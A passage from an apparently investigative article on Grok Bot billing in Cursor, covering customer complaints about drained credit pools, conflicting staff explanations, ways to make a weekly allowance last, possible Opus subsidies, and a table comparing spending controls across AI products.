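Another customer in the thread had set up automations in Cursor that used only Cursor's own models. Grok Bot then ran on models the customer couldn't choose and used up the separate pool for other companies' models along with the on-demand budget, which froze the automations until the end of the month. The employee confirmed that Cursor had no spending limits for individual products.

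The August complaint about unexplained Claude charges involved larger sums. In *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool*, the first customer reported losing $275 in credits, about $100 of it before the weekly meter reached 75%. The Cursor employee eventually said that a Bot's own subagents count against the weekly allowance, which ruled out the customer's main theory but left the charges unexplained. Another user later wrote that Cursor had fixed the problem. The first customer hadn't got the credits back and had cancelled.

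Staff have also given conflicting accounts of which pool Grok Bot uses. In *Is Grok Bot usage separate from Cursor plan?*, an employee told a Pro customer that Grok Bot didn't use the plan's $20 monthly credit for specific models. But in *Custom model usage keeps rising when exclusively using Grok or Composer*, snowmead asked why the pool for other models was filling up, and an employee said Grok Bot was one of the main causes. Both answers could be right if snowmead had already used up the weekly allowance, or if Cursor had changed the rules between the two replies.

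### Making an allowance last

Other customers complain that the allowance itself is too small. One customer on Cursor's $200-a-month Ultra plan used 65% of the weekly allowance on the first day and 99% by the end of the third, according to *Grok Bot Ultra users*. The customer's records for the second and third days showed about 284 million tokens, 84% of them cached text.

A Cursor employee blamed the long conversations, since a Bot rereads the whole history at every turn. They first advised starting a new conversation for each task. At Opus prices, rereading 150,000 cached tokens costs 3 cents per step, while rereading 10,000 costs 0.2 cents.

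Several customers didn't know they could start a second conversation with the same Bot, and one asked whether doing so defeated the purpose of the product. It goes against the design, which treats a Bot as a colleague with one continuing conversation. The Bot's separate memory should preserve some of what it has learned, but the user may have to repeat the details of the current job.

The employee also suggested running routines less often, because one that runs every few minutes can run 100 times a day. The remaining suggestions were to define tasks narrowly and to give coding work to Cloud Agents. On the older plans, work given to Cloud Agents counts against the Cursor allowance instead. On The X Subscription, using them would help much less, because a Cloud Agent that runs on Grok draws on the same pool as the Bot.

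### Whether the model affects the allowance

Since Grok Bot adopted a single rate per token in the autumn, the price a customer pays per token apparently no longer depends on which model is used. Before that, a customer whose Bot moved to Opus might have paid more for the same work.

The model can still affect how long an allowance lasts, because models differ in how much they write, how many steps they take and how often they fail. If a weak model fails at a job and a strong one repeats it, the job uses roughly twice as much of the customer's allowance.

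Because customers pay the same rate per token whichever model runs, SpaceX keeps the savings when the router picks a cheaper one. Customers would therefore do best with the strongest model, unless a smaller one is faster, while SpaceX has a reason to use the cheapest model they will accept. Musk promised the "best outcome", but customers can't check whether they get it because they have no record of which model was used.

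Cloud Agents differ because the choice of model affects how quickly they use up Cursor's allowance. In an older thread, *Cursor using MAX even when disabled*, a Cursor employee explained that Opus 4.5 used up the limits faster because Cursor calculated usage from each model's list price. A customer who wants to save money can therefore choose a cheaper model for a Cloud Agent, but not for the Bot that starts it.

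### Whether SpaceX subsidizes Opus

The claim that SpaceX loses money on every request to Opus is plausible but unproven. 华尔街见闻 states that the platform pays the full cost of the outside models and quotes an unnamed commenter who argues that SpaceX's subsidy grows with each use, but it cites no contract, invoice or company statement.

Judging by the customers' figures, the plans are generous relative to list prices. The Pro customer's dashboard listed $69.94 of Grok Bot usage, which the app showed as 35% of the weekly allowance. The full weekly allowance would then be worth about $200, ten times what the same plan includes each month for specific models in the editor. The Ultra customer's tokens from the second and third days would have cost at least $229 on Opus 5.5 or $210 on Grok 4.7 at list prices, but they used only about a third of one week's allowance.

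But list prices aren't SpaceX's costs. SpaceX runs Grok on its own computers, which probably costs it less than it charges developers, and Anthropic may give it a discount on Claude. Many subscribers also use only part of their allowance. Showing that SpaceX subsidizes Opus would require knowing what it pays Anthropic and how much of the subscription money goes to Grok Bot.

Musk's 1 November admission about serving costs concerned the whole product and didn't mention Opus. 송 reported in *머스크 “그록 봇 서빙 비용, 매출 대비 지속 불가능”* (2026) that he posted it within 23 minutes of a customer's complaint. Some customers called the tighter limits an "indirect rug pull", according to TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026).

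### Spending controls in other products

Other companies also combine a fixed allowance with paid extra usage, but some set a separate limit on expensive models. When Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 a standard part of its Max plans, it let subscribers spend up to half of their weekly limit on that model. Anthropic says subscribers who reach their plan's limit can continue with usage credits. The cap prevents one expensive model from using up the whole weekly limit, and Grok Bot's customers can't set such a cap themselves.

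Google took a similar approach with Antigravity, its coding agent. A company reply in *[URGENT] Pro Subscriber*, a forum thread from no later than March 2026, describes generous limits for the cheaper Gemini Flash and a smaller quota for the most advanced models, with the option to buy more credits. The customer who started the thread complained of a seven-day lockout and blamed a quota error. A hard limit caps spending, but an error in measuring usage can then block someone's work for a week.

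SpaceX's older SuperGrok plans pause paid features at the weekly limit but still provide the free allowance for chat and voice, according to SpaceXSI. Customers can then buy credits or turn on automatic top-ups. If they leave top-ups off, this is safer than Grok Bot's system on the older Cursor plans, because they spend more only when they choose to buy credits.

The table separates the controls that limit a bill from those that only make each step cheaper.

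| Control | Example | Does it limit the bill? |
|---|---|---|
| No on-demand usage | Grok Bot on older Cursor plans | Yes, the Bot stops when its allowance runs out |
| Monthly on-demand limit | Grok Bot on older Cursor plans | Mostly, but a running Bot can pass it |
| Prepaid credit without automatic top-ups | The X Subscription | Yes, to the credit already bought |
| Cap on an expensive model | Fable 5 on Claude's Max plans | No, it saves part of the allowance for other models |
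| Usage meter or warning | Grok Bot's weekly meter | No, the user still has to act |
| Cheaper model or less reasoning | Cursor's model picker, ChatGPT's thinking levels | No, the agent can still take more steps |
| Fresh conversation | Grok Bot | No, it only reduces rereading |

Routing is one of the controls that reduce the cost of each step. If a router halves the cost of a step and the Bot then takes three times as many steps, the job costs 50% more. Only a hard stop prevents that, but it also stops the Bot's routines. If the allowance ran out on Friday, a Bot that watches for customer complaints would miss any that arrived between then and the weekly reset.
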